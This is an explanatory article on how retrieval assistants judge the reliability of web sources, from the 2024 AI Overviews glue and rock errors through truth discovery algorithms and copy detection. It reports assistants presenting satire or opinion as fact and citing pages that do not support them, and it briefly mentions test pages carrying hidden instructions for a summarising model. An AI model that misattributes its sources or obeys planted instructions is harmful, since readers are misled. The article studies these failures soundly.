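# Estimating source reliability in retrieval assistants that read sarcastic and pseudonymous web testimony

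## How retrieval assistants answer from web pages, and what source reliability means

A retrieval assistant is a language model that searches for documents, reads them and writes an answer from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Without search, a model has only its training text, which ends at some date, whereas a search can bring in yesterday's news or an obscure repair manual. But the answer then depends on pages that strangers wrote. Some of those pages are jokes, and many come from people whose identity nobody knows. The assistant therefore needs to estimate source reliability, the probability that a claim made by a given source is true.

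### The AI Overviews errors of May 2024

In May 2024 Google extended AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of its search results, to everyone in the United States. Within days users were sharing absurd examples, including advice to use non-toxic glue to stop cheese sliding off a pizza and a claim that geologists recommend eating "at least one small rock a day". 404 Media, a technology news site, traced the glue advice to a Reddit post from 11 years earlier, by a user with a vulgar pseudonym. The rock advice came almost unchanged from a 2021 headline in the satirical newspaper The Onion, according to The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion*. Many of the circulating screenshots were fake, but Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* reports first-hand confirmation that the rock answer was real.

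Google explained the errors in a blog post, *AI Overviews*. It wrote that AI Overviews work on top of its ordinary search ranking and show only information that top web results back up, so errors tend to come from misreading a query or a nuance of language, or from a shortage of good pages. Practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and hardly anyone had written about it seriously, which made the question a "data void". A geological software company had republished the satire that did exist, and the overview linked to the company's website. Google blamed the glue answer on "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums", but defended forums as a frequent source of authentic first-hand information.

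By this account, the search found a page on the topic, and the overview represented the page's wording fairly. The error was in treating that wording as advice.

Google reported more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and humour, and limited user-generated content in answers where it could mislead. It also stopped showing overviews for some queries where they had not been helpful, and tightened the conditions for health questions. These changes control when an overview appears or which kinds of page it draws on. As Google described them, none involves estimating how often a particular author is right.

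In June 2024 Fortune reported that the glue answer still sometimes appeared after the announcement, and cited a marketing firm, BrightEdge, whose data showed AI Overviews falling from 84% of searches to 15%. Google disputed those figures, saying they came from an unrepresentative set of queries. The product has changed a good deal since then. For a New York Times article that ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the startup Oumi checked 4,326 searches and found 91% of the overviews accurate in February 2026, up from 85% the previous October. Google objected that the benchmark contained errors and did not resemble what people search for. The overviews still cite forum and social media posts. Among the 5,380 sources they cited, Facebook ranked second and Reddit fourth.

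### One question through the pipeline

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to stop cheese sliding off a pizza. In a cooking forum thread on that question, an account with a silly name has suggested glue, several people have replied with laughter, and one has posted a real recipe. A person reading the thread would know from the username and replies that the glue was a joke. What reaches the assistant depends on a series of steps, which Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) survey in detail in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*.

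**Rewriting the query.** The assistant turns the question into one or more searches. Google calls its version "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners, which gives the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds. The model might generate separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. Some systems have the model draft a hypothetical answer and then look for pages that resemble it. This step can't lose information about a source, because none has been retrieved yet, but it can bias which pages are retrieved. Tang and colleagues point out that the retriever will match the generated text whether or not the documents support it. A draft answer that assumed the cheese needs an adhesive would bring back pages about adhesives.

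**Searching.** Keyword search rewards pages that share the query's exact terms. Dense search converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores a pair by the inner product of the two lists, so that a paraphrase can match as well. Many systems run both and merge the rankings, often by reciprocal rank fusion:

score(p) = Σᵢ 1 / (k + rankᵢ(p))

Here rankᵢ(p) is the position of passage p in ranking i, and k is a constant that keeps the top few places from dominating. The formula scores a passage only on its closeness to the query, regardless of who wrote it, so a thread whose title repeats the user's question will score well even if its contents are silly.

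The ranking step can use information about the source. According to Google's guide, its AI features are based on the core ranking and quality systems of Search, and other systems block spam. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's similarity score by a prior for its type of source, a probability of reliability set before anyone looks at the document's claims. Such signals are coarse for a forum, where many authors post under one web address. Other rerankers use a language model to order the candidates, typically by how well they answer the query, which is again a measure of relevance.

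Pages are often too long to use whole, so systems cut them into chunks. A system with its own document collection does this before any query arrives. The simplest method takes a fixed number of tokens, or word fragments, with some overlap between neighbouring chunks. In the pizza thread, a chunk around the glue suggestion could easily leave out the forum's name, the thread's title, the username and the laughing replies, so that the suggestion reads as ordinary cooking advice.

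Engineers know the problem mostly as one of finding things. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes paragraphs that never mention the title of the paper they belong to, so a query naming the paper cannot find them. The experimenters rebuilt the index with the title attached to every paragraph and reran their hardest search condition, at a sample size of 200, with five different models reading the results. Retrieval improved greatly, and the answers improved with it. The title went only into the index, so the models read the same form of text as before. The experiment shows that a title helps a search find a paragraph, but it did not test whether a title helps a model judge one.

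In contextual retrieval, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, a language model writes a note of 50 to 100 tokens on each chunk's place in its document, and the system attaches the note to the chunk before indexing. Engineering teams have reported gains of 5–15% in retrieval precision, according to *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). A rival method, late chunking, runs the whole document through the embedding model before dividing it into chunks. *Reconstructing Context* (2025) compares the two methods and finds that neither is a definitive solution. A note reading "a joke reply in a cooking thread" would help in the pizza case, but the model writing the note would first have to recognize that the reply was a joke.

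**Reading.** By default, the system pastes the surviving passages into the model's prompt next to the question. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for the search function of its Claude models, lists the fields returned for each result: the address, the title, the content and a "page age", defined as when the site was last updated. There is no field for the author, and a page's last update may be years later than a comment on it. The username and the replies can still reach the model inside the content. However, newer versions of the tool let Claude write code that filters out irrelevant material before the results reach the prompt. A filter that looks for cooking advice might well drop a row of laughing replies because they contain nothing about cheese.

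When a retrieval assistant writes its answer, it can leave out who made a claim, or the tone in which it was made, even when both are plain in the page it cites. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists from 22 organisations assess more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In one answer, Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, when this was the opinion of a politician interviewed in the source. Asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity used lines from a satirical column without indicating that they were satire. The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained that the assistants "treat all sources as equally reliable", with personal blogs alongside established news organisations. Most of the answers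 date from around May and June 2025, and the models behind the products have changed since then.

Citations only partly let a reader recover what the earlier steps dropped. In an example from Google's Gemini developer documentation, each source is returned with a redirect link, a title that is only a domain name, such as "aljazeera.com", and the parts of the answer it supports. With titles like these, a joke and a careful reply from the same forum would have the same label. Anthropic's tool returns up to 150 characters of the cited text, which is enough to include the sentence about glue but probably not the laughter that marks it as a joke.

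A cited page may also not be where a statement came from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that a model can answer from memory and then attach a merely plausible source. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, highlighted a case from the EBU research in which Gemini named a satirical Radio France segment as its source but linked to a Telegraph video. In Oumi's February 2026 test, 56% of the correct overviews linked to pages that did not fully support them, up from 37% in October, even though accuracy had improved.

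Google has since restored some of the missing information to the display. Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, announced that previews of forum and social media posts would show the creator's name, handle or community name, which helps readers who check them. Budaraju describes what readers see next to the links, but does not specify whether the names affect the model's answer.

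### Source, claim and reliability

A claim is a statement that is true or false, and its source is whatever it comes from, such as a site, publication, author or account. The source of the glue advice could be Reddit as a whole or the single account that posted it, and there is no reason to trust the two equally. Testimony is a statement that someone offers as a report of how things are and that the reader cannot check directly. Most of what an assistant retrieves is testimony. The Onion's headline has the form of a claim about geologists, but it is not testimony, because its writers never offered it as a report.

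The reliability of a source is the share of its claims that are true, and its coverage is the share of questions on which it makes any claim at all. In an invented example, an encyclopedia answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 38 right, so its coverage is 0.40 and its reliability is 0.95. A forum answers 90 of the same questions and gets 54 right, so its coverage is 0.90 and its reliability is 0.60. The forum gives more correct answers than the encyclopedia (54 against 38) but also far more wrong ones (36 against 2). *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the same trade-off between curated collections, which a service can trust but which have gaps, and the open web, which has something on almost everything but is uneven in quality.

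Relevance is how closely a page bears on the question, whether or not the page is true. The satirical article on eating rocks, for example, was extremely relevant to its query.

Credibility is how believable a source appears to a reader or a model, and it can be higher or lower than the source's reliability warrants. A geological software company's website looks like a sensible place to read about rocks, but the satire on it was still untrue. ChatGPT and Copilot both drew on prvnizpravy.cz, a Czech site that the Czech army's secret service had designated as a spreader of Russian disinformation. Labels can also raise credibility. MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* (2026) notes that Google's screenshots sometimes put forum posts under the heading "Expert Advice", although the heading doesn't show that the posters are experts. People can also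 exploit the credibility of an assistant's own answers. Dupré's *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (2026) reports the FBI's allegation that an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to pose as a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

A reliable source may also have no information on the question. When the Georgian public broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, the assistant found nothing on the broadcaster's site, 1tv.ge, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge" Musk had not. It thus attributed to a reputable broadcaster a claim the broadcaster had not made. GPB called this a logical error, since a broadcaster that has published nothing on an event has neither confirmed nor denied it.

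### Three questions about a retrieved statement

Whether to believe a statement on a web page depends on what its author meant, how often that author is right, and whether anyone else confirms it. Each requires different evidence, though people can easily lump them together as "trust". Tone, setting and other readers' replies help show what the author meant. Judging how often the author is right requires earlier claims by that author that someone has been able to check. Corroboration requires support from a second source that did not take the claim from the first.

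A source's sincerity, its accuracy when sincere, and the independent support for its claim need separate judgments, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. If a chemist makes a claim as a joke, being right nineteen times in twenty when serious does not support it. An entirely sincere poster may still be wrong about most things. Counting the pages that repeat a statement can also mislead badly. After May 2024, a search for glue and pizza would have turned up a great many pages, nearly all of them news stories about the same old Reddit post.

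## Estimating reliability from agreement between sources

An assistant rarely knows in advance how often a website or forum account is right. When many sources answer many of the same questions, truth discovery algorithms can use the pattern of agreement between them to estimate which claims are true and which sources are reliable at the same time. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the field as combining noisy information from several sources by estimating how reliable each one is. Most methods start from a table with a row for each question and a column for each source. Each cell contains the source's answer, or is blank if it gave none.

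### Majority and weighted votes

The simplest method is majority vote, which picks the answer that most sources give. It treats all sources as equally reliable, so it can go wrong when they aren't. For example, if a source with reliability 0.9 answers X to a question with two possible answers, and two sources with reliability 0.6 answer Y, majority vote picks Y.

X is more likely than Y, assuming the sources err independently and the prior is even. If X is true, the 0.9 source is right and both 0.6 sources are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If Y is true, the 0.9 source is wrong and both 0.6 sources are right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The posterior for X, which is its probability given this evidence, is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8.

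A weighted vote reaches the same result by addition. Each source of reliability p gets the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p))

which is the logarithm of its odds of being right. The 0.9 source has a weight of 2.20. The 0.6 sources have 0.41 each, or 0.81 together. X wins by 1.39, which is the logarithm of 4, so the odds on X are four to one. On this scale it takes six sources of reliability 0.6 to outvote one of reliability 0.9. A source that is right half the time has no weight, and a source that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

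When a question has many possible wrong answers, agreement should count for more, because two mistaken sources will seldom make the same mistake. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, use the weight log(np / (1 − p)), where n is the number of wrong answers available. With n = 1 this is the formula above. With n = 10 the result of the example reverses. The 0.9 source has a weight of 4.50, the two 0.6 sources have a combined weight of 5.42, and Y becomes the more probable answer, at about 0.69. However, the formula assumes that a mistaken source is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers. This assumption fails when a popular misconception or a joke that has spread makes one wrong answer far more common than the rest.

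### Learning the weights without known answers

These calculations need the reliability of every source, which is usually unknown. Truth discovery estimates it iteratively. The algorithm guesses the true answers by majority vote, scores each source by how often it matches those guesses, turns the scores into weights and votes again. It repeats the last three steps until the answers stop changing.

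In a hypothetical case, two repair manuals and three forums answer the same ten yes/no questions about a boiler. Both manuals are right every time. Exactly one forum is wrong on each of the first nine questions, with each forum wrong three times, and all three are wrong on the tenth. Majority vote therefore gets the first nine questions right by four votes to one and the tenth wrong by three votes to two.

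Each manual matches nine of those ten majority answers, and each forum matches seven. A source with a perfect record would get an infinite weight, so the calculation below adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every record.

| Round | Manual's score | Forum's score | Manual's weight | Forum's weight | Tenth question: manuals against forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/12 | 8/12 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 3.22 against 2.08 |
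| 2 | 11/12 | 7/12 | 2.40 | 0.34 | 4.80 against 1.01 |

In the first round, the two manuals outweigh the three forums on the tenth question because the forums' scattered errors on the other nine questions have lowered their scores. The answer therefore changes to the correct one, which raises the manuals' scores and lowers the forums' further. By the second round, the correct answer has a posterior probability of about 0.98, and nothing changes after that.

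### The Dawid–Skene model

The best-known version of this loop is in Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). It shows how to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records, even though nobody can check the records for errors because the patient's true state is unknown.

Their model replaces the single reliability score with a table for each observer, now usually called a confusion matrix, which holds the probability of each answer given each true state. Doctors, for example, have different rates and types of errors, according to teaching slides from ESSLLI (2016), a European summer school. A doctor might detect a disease in 95% of the patients who have it but also report it in half of those who don't. A "yes" from this doctor is weak evidence of disease, because it is only about twice as likely for an ill patient as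 for a healthy one. A "no" is strong evidence of health, because it is ten times as likely for a healthy patient (50%) as for an ill one (5%). A single reliability score would give the two answers the same weight.

Expectation-maximisation (EM) fits the model by alternating between two steps. We write π(c) for the share of patients whose true state is c, and e(k | c) for the probability that a given doctor answers k when the true state is c.

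The expectation step holds the error tables fixed and computes the probability of each true state for each patient:

P(patient is in state c) ∝ π(c) × ∏ e(k | c), multiplying over the doctors, each with the answer k that he or she gave

The maximisation step holds those probabilities fixed and re-estimates the tables. For each doctor, e(k | c) becomes the number of state-c patients for whom the doctor answered k, divided by the number of state-c patients the doctor saw. Because the patients' states are uncertain, these counts are sums of probabilities, so a patient with a 70% probability of being in state c adds 0.7. Each share π(c) becomes the average probability of state c across all patients. This step resembles the boiler loop, but it uses the probability of every possible answer, whereas the boiler loop chose one answer per question in every round.

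Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" way of obtaining maximum-likelihood estimates, the error rates that make the observed answers most probable. But the function EM climbs is not convex, so it can have several peaks, and the algorithm may stop at a lower one, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Spectral Methods meet EM*. To give EM a better starting point, they first use an algebraic method to get rough error tables from the data, which EM then refines. They prove that this combination converges at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

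The model can beat majority vote by a wide margin when many of the observers are useless. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case in which most of the paid workers are spammers, and majority vote fails no matter how many workers there are, while the Dawid–Skene estimate still converges on the truth. The confusion matrix helps explain this. A worker who answers "yes" to everything has the same probability of saying "yes" whatever the truth is, so the answer cancels out of the expectation step.

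Web sources leave most of the table blank because no site covers every question. These gaps are a minor mathematical problem. Stan's *data coding models*, a guide for users of the statistical software, describes extending the model to raters who skip items as relatively straightforward.

### TruthFinder

Yin, Han and Yu (2008), in *Truth Discovery with Multiple Conflicting Information Providers on the Web*, took the loop to websites that give conflicting details about the same product. Their algorithm, TruthFinder, starts with the same trustworthiness t for every site. It counts a claim as false only if every site that makes it is wrong:

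confidence of a claim = 1 − ∏ (1 − t), multiplying over the sites that make the claim

A site's trustworthiness is then the average confidence of its claims, and the algorithm alternates between the two calculations until they settle.

In the example of X and Y, this formula gives X a confidence of 0.9 and Y a confidence of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, so it agrees with the weighted vote. But a third source of reliability 0.6 supporting Y would raise Y to 0.94 and reverse the choice, whereas reversing the weighted vote would take six such sources in total. Fewer sources can reverse TruthFinder's choice because its formula counts only support. Even a site that is right three times in ten adds to the confidence of any claim it makes, though its log-odds weight would be negative.

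TruthFinder also adjusts the confidence score of each claim according to other claims about the same thing. If one bookshop lists an author with initials and another gives the full name, each listing raises the other's score, while two incompatible names lower each other's scores. The algorithm then damps the scores because some sites copy from others.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong and colleagues at Google tried the idea on a large part of the web. They proposed judging a site by whether its facts are correct, whereas search engines had relied on outside signals such as links. They call reliability "accuracy", and a site with few facts is not penalized if those facts are right.

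The study used 2.8 billion statements in the form of triples, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA), which 16 extraction programs had pulled from more than two billion pages. The programs made many mistakes, and the team's earlier work had found extraction errors to be far more common than errors on the pages, so a naive method could lower a site's score for something the site never published.

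Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with eight pages and five extractors. Four of the pages state that Obama's nationality is American, two state that it is Kenyan and two give no nationality. The extractors return "USA" twelve times and "Kenya" twelve times, so counting extractions gives a tie. Dong and colleagues instead use a model with two layers. One layer estimates whether a page contains a statement, given how reliable each extractor is, and the other estimates whether the statement is true, given how reliable each page is. Once the model has worked out what each page states, it has four pages for "USA" and two for "Kenya". If every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible wrong answers, "USA" gets a probability of 0.995.

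About 74% of the web addresses yielded fewer than five triples, and more than a billion pages yielded just one, which left little evidence for judging each one. When a page had fewer than five triples, the researchers merged it with other pages from the same site that gave the same kind of fact. If that was still too few, they merged it with the whole site. They also split sources with more than 10,000 triples to save computing time. Merging small sources reduced the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities from 0.105 to 0.090 and raised the share of triples that received a probability from 85% to 94%.

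The team scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million sites. To check the scores, they sampled 100 sites that scored above 0.9 and examined ten triples from each. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy, meaning that the facts were correct, correctly extracted, on the site's main topic and not trivial. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's link-based measure, so the method had found accurate sites that few others link to. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but the method placed all 15 in the bottom half for accuracy.

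These are good results for sites that publish many checkable facts. The 100 sampled sites had between hundreds and millions of triples each, so the manual check is weak evidence about the small sources that needed merging. Merging also works poorly for forums because it gives a careful poster and a joker the same score. Dong and colleagues report that forum sites often scored low, and cite a Yahoo Answers page with the claim that Catherine Zeta-Jones is from New Zealand, when she was born in Wales.

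### When agreement is enough

All these methods estimate reliability from agreement, but the same pattern of agreement can have more than one explanation. The methods can recover the truth only if enough sources answer enough of the same questions, the sources are better than chance on average, and they make their errors independently.

A little algebra shows why overlap matters. Take yes/no questions, and write d = 2p − 1 for a source's advantage over guessing, so that a perfect source has d = 1 and a coin has d = 0. Two independent sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

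p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = (1 + d₁d₂) / 2

If two sources agree on 80% of questions, then d₁d₂ = 0.6. That fits a perfect source alongside one of reliability 0.8, and it fits two sources of about 0.89 equally well. No amount of extra data on the same two sources will tell these cases apart. With three sources there are three agreement rates, and the equations have a solution:

d₁² = (d₁d₂)(d₁d₃) / (d₂d₃)

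So this simple setting requires at least three sources, and each pair needs enough questions in common to measure its agreement rate. If the boiler example had only its tenth question, the three forums would outvote the two manuals. The forums would score 2/3 for matching the majority, and the manuals would score 1/3 for disagreeing with it. These scores give the forums and manuals equal and opposite weights, so the manuals' dissent would count as further support for the forums' wrong answer, which would get a probability of 0.97. This happens because the algorithm uses the same vote to choose the answer and to score the sources. A short track record causes a similar problem for a single account, and a question that only one source answers provides no evidence of agreement.

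The formula for d₁² also has two square roots. Suppose three independent sources have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their pairwise agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%. Three sources with reliabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree at the same rates, because sources that are usually wrong on yes/no questions usually give the same wrong answer. In this mirror solution, every true answer becomes false and every reliable source becomes unreliable. Both solutions produce identical tables, so we cannot tell from the data which is correct.

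Algorithms choose between the two mirror-image solutions by assuming that sources are right more often than not, whether they start from majority vote or give every source an initial accuracy of 0.8, as Dong and colleagues do. One or two bad sources do little harm, since the loop can detect them and give them negative weights. But if three parody accounts answer most yes/no questions falsely, the loop would rate them as reliable and reverse nearly every answer. This error is less likely when questions have many possible answers, because mistaken sources then tend to give different answers unless something leads them to the same mistake.

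Independence is probably the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the two manuals from the earlier example now have reliability 0.9, and three forums repeat the posts of one user who is right 60% of the time. The forums always agree with one another, so they win every vote and the algorithm rates them as perfect. Each manual matches them with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, so the algorithm rates the manuals as barely better than guessing. More questions would reduce the uncertainty in these estimates without correcting them. Copying is the obvious cause of dependence on the web, but sources can also share errors because they have the same background.

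Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, tested the condition on language models. Thirteen "agents", each a model with a particular set-up, answered 160 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. The six agents built on variants of Llama 3.2 were the least accurate, at 43% to 49%. Majority vote got 62.4% of the answers right, and Dawid–Skene got 50.0%. Dawid–Skene ranked the six Llama agents as the most reliable, and its answers matched their most common answer on 98.8% of the questions.

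The Dawid–Skene code was sound. On artificial data from 13 independent agents, some very inaccurate, it reached 99.2% accuracy, against 97.8% for majority vote. Shared errors explained the difference between the two trials. Berti-Equille also tried discounting the votes so that all agents built on the same model counted together as about one vote, which raised accuracy on MMLU to 71.6%. However, the discount helped when the largest group of agents sharing a model was weaker than the other agents and hurt when it was the strongest, and no statistic computed without known answers could distinguish the two cases.

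### What a few known answers add

Known answers break the tie between the true solution and its mirror. Suppose someone has looked up one answer, and all three sources in the earlier example got it right. The probability of that result is 0.504 if their reliabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but 0.006 if they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so this check favours the first set by 84 to one. In this example, a single question would favour the mirror about one time in ten, but that risk shrinks quickly with each further known answer. The algorithm can then hold the known answers fixed while it estimates the rest, or use them to set the sources' starting scores.

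Dong and colleagues set the initial scores by how well each source matched Freebase, a large public database of facts, and the error fell from 0.105 to 0.054. This may overstate the improvement, because Freebase also supplied more than half of the labels used to measure the error. Merging small sources, which had reduced the error before, now raised it slightly, to 0.059. The researchers explain that good initial scores help most when each source has little data, and that merging loses some of the detail about individual sources.

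A few known answers help much less with shared errors. When Berti-Equille fixed between 1% and 20% of the answers in advance, accuracy on the remaining MMLU questions changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. Picking the agent that did best on 20 labelled questions worked far better. It gave 80.5% accuracy on MMLU, against 71.1% for the discounted vote, and beat every voting method tested on three of the four benchmarks. This approach is poorly suited to web sources. Every agent could answer all 20 questions, but a page about one boiler part will probably contain none of the facts that someone has already checked.

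Researchers also need known answers to find out which algorithm works best. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017), which compares twelve truth discovery methods, reports from experiments on synthetic data that having too few known answers biases the comparison.

### Language models as readers of claims

To run these methods on ordinary web pages, someone first has to build the table of sources and claims. Dong and colleagues could extract only the kinds of fact that had a place in Freebase, such as a date of birth or a nationality. Freebase has no place for advice about cheese on pizza, and two pages may make the same claim in entirely different words. A language model can split prose into claims and judge whether another page supports them, so truth discovery can be applied to a much wider range of text.

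*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) describes a system of this kind for search assistants, called Truthful Text Summarization. To score a page, a language model writes a summary from other pages in the search results and splits it into single claims. It then notes whether the page supports each claim, contradicts it or does not address it. Because the claims come from other pages, the page's author cannot choose which claims it is judged on. The system removes pages with low scores and writes the final summary from the rest.

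The score rewards agreement beyond what chance would produce. For each claim, the page gains a point if it takes the same stance as another page. It loses a point if its stance on a different claim happens to match the other page's stance on yet another claim. A page that contradicts everything matches its peers equally often either way, so its expected score is zero. For two pages i and j, the expected score is

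2π(1 − π) × αᵢαⱼ × ηᵢηⱼ

where π is the share of claims that are true and α is the probability that a page takes a stance at all. The last quantity, η, is a page's probability of supporting a true claim minus its probability of supporting a false one. For a source equally accurate on both kinds of claim, η is the same as d = 2p − 1 above. The mirror problem therefore remains, since reversing the sign of every η leaves the scores as they were. Jiang and colleagues rule it out by assuming that the other pages are informative on average. They also assume that pages err independently once the truth is given.

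The researchers tested Truthful Text Summarization on questions from Natural Questions and ClashEval. An ordinary summary gave the right answer to 25.1% of the questions from Natural Questions and 15.6% of those from ClashEval. Keeping only claims with majority support raised this to 38.6% and 38.4%, and Truthful Text Summarization reached 72.3% and 77.1%. When the researchers added four pages that contradicted every claim in ClashEval, those pages scored well on simple majority agreement but near zero on the new score.

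The tests favoured the method, though. Apart from a small case study with real web pages, they used sources written by a language model, and five in every seven were correct by design: four faithful paraphrases of the correct answer and one terse page. The other two were a deceptive page and one containing hidden instructions to the summarising model, which probably explain much of the ordinary summary's poor result. Pages that repeat one consistent false story, supporting some claims and contradicting others, would also agree with each other more than they would by chance, so enough of them could score well.

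Other systems use the language model for different steps. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) has a model generate fact-checking questions from documents, and repeatedly takes a weighted vote among the sources' answers. *AuthRank* (2025), built for reports on computer security threats, uses a prompt that lists the claims in two texts and asks whether one text could have cited the other.

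A model can also skip the loop and settle the conflict itself. Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026), in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o-mini the conflicting values that different sources reported for a book, a film or a flight, and asked for the correct ones. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of returned values that are correct with the share of correct values returned. The best prompts beat the best of four older methods on every dataset:

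| Dataset | Best older method | Best GPT-4o-mini prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Book authors, 894 sources | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Film directors, 15 sources | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Flight times and gates, 38 sources | 0.82 | 0.91 |

To check whether the model had memorized the flight timetables in training, Kucuk and colleagues replaced the flight numbers with meaningless codes. The best score fell only from 0.912 to 0.905, and they conclude that the model mainly used the consistency among the sources. Part of its advantage may also come from recognizing when two sources have written the same departure time in different formats, which the older methods can miss because they compare strings of characters. The model saw the values for one item at a time, so it could not estimate from the data how often a source was right about other items. The approach also did not carry over well between models. Claude Sonnet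 4.6 scored 0.34 on the flight data with the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4o-mini.

Timing is a further obstacle for an assistant with a user waiting. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that truth discovery repeats a calculation over a whole body of claims until the results settle, which doesn't suit a system that must decide on a single claim immediately. The scoring method of Jiang and colleagues works within a single query, but used about 174,000 input tokens on average and cost roughly seven cents each time. They suggest running it on a sample of searches instead and building up a reputation for each source. This would soon give a reputation to sites that appear in thousands of searches, but might miss those that turn up only for a rare question.

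## Copied and repeated claims

Agreement between two sources supports a claim only to the extent that they would have been unlikely to agree if it were false. Two independent sources of reliability 0.8 seldom make the same mistake, so on a yes/no question with an even prior, their agreement gives odds of sixteen to one that the claim is true. If the second source copied the first, it would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, so the odds stay at the four to one from the first source alone.

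A small example shows how copying affects iterated voting. The correct answer to each of five yes/no questions is yes. Source A answers yes to all five. Source B answers yes to two and no to three, and source C copies B.

| Source | Answers | True reliability | Score after the first vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes, yes, yes, yes, yes | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| B | yes, yes, no, no, no | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| C, a copy of B | yes, yes, no, no, no | 0.4 | 1.0 |

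B and C outvote A on the last three questions, so A matches the majority on only two of the five and the copied source looks perfect. In the next round, A's score is 3/7 once we add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each record, as in the boiler example. Because this score is below one half, A's "yes" now counts slightly in favour of "no", and the algorithm gives each of the three wrong answers a probability of 0.98.

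If the algorithm identified C as a copy, it could drop C's votes. A and B would then tie on the last three questions, which is better than a confident error. One more independent source answering yes throughout would settle all three correctly, whereas if C were still counted, that source would only produce a tie.

### Detecting copying from shared errors

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because independent sources seldom make the same mistake. Two good atlases can agree on every capital city without copying, since both are right. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turned this idea into an algorithm six years before Dong's work on Knowledge-Based Trust.

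Let ε be the error rate of an independent source, m the number of wrong answers available, and c the share of a copier's answers that are copied. Each question that two sources both answer multiplies the odds that one copies from the other by a factor. The last column uses ε = 0.2, c = 0.8 and m = 100, the researchers' settings for a collection of book listings.

| The two sources give | Factor | Value |
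|---|---|---|
| the same true answer | 1 − c + c/(1 − ε) | 1.2 |
| the same false answer | 1 − c + cm/ε | 400 |
| different answers | 1 − c | 0.2 |

If the prior probability that two sources are dependent is 0.2, one shared error raises it to 0.99, while ten shared truths raise it only to 0.61. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so a shared error multiplies the odds of dependence by 4.2 instead of 400. The three errors that B and C share would still raise the probability of copying to 0.96 if the algorithm had identified them as errors. If it took the majority's answers as true, B and C would appear to share five correct answers, and the probability would be only 0.38.

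Dong and colleagues estimate copying before the first vote, allowing for the possibility that any shared answer is false. The algorithm then alternates between choosing answers and re-estimating who copied. In their example, five sources list the employers of five database researchers. The first source is right every time. The fourth and fifth copy the third, with some errors, so a plain vote picks the wrong employer for three of the researchers. In its first round, the algorithm estimates a 0.99 probability of copying among those three sources, but also a 0.87 probability of copying between the first two, which share three answers. Discounting the suspected copies corrects two of the three wrong employers. The answers that the first two sources share now all appear true, so the estimated probability that one copied the other falls to 0.18. Estimating each source's accuracy as well corrects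 the last employer.

The discount is partial because a copier may supply some answers of its own. The algorithm counts sources one at a time and multiplies each vote by 1 − cP for every earlier source with the same answer, where P is the probability that the two sources are dependent. If three sources agree, with P = 0.4 for each pair and c = 0.8, their votes are 1, 0.68 and 0.46, for a total of 2.14 instead of 3.

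The researchers tested their methods on AbeBooks.com, where 877 bookshops listed 1,263 computer science books, often naming different authors for the same book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Share of author lists correct |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 0.71 |
| Source accuracy only | 0.79 |
| Copy detection only | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.87 |
| Both, plus similarity between author lists | 0.89 |

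Methods that learn how accurate each source is but ignore copying can perform worse than plain voting. TruthFinder and the other methods of this kind did so on artificial data in which 80% of the sources were copiers.
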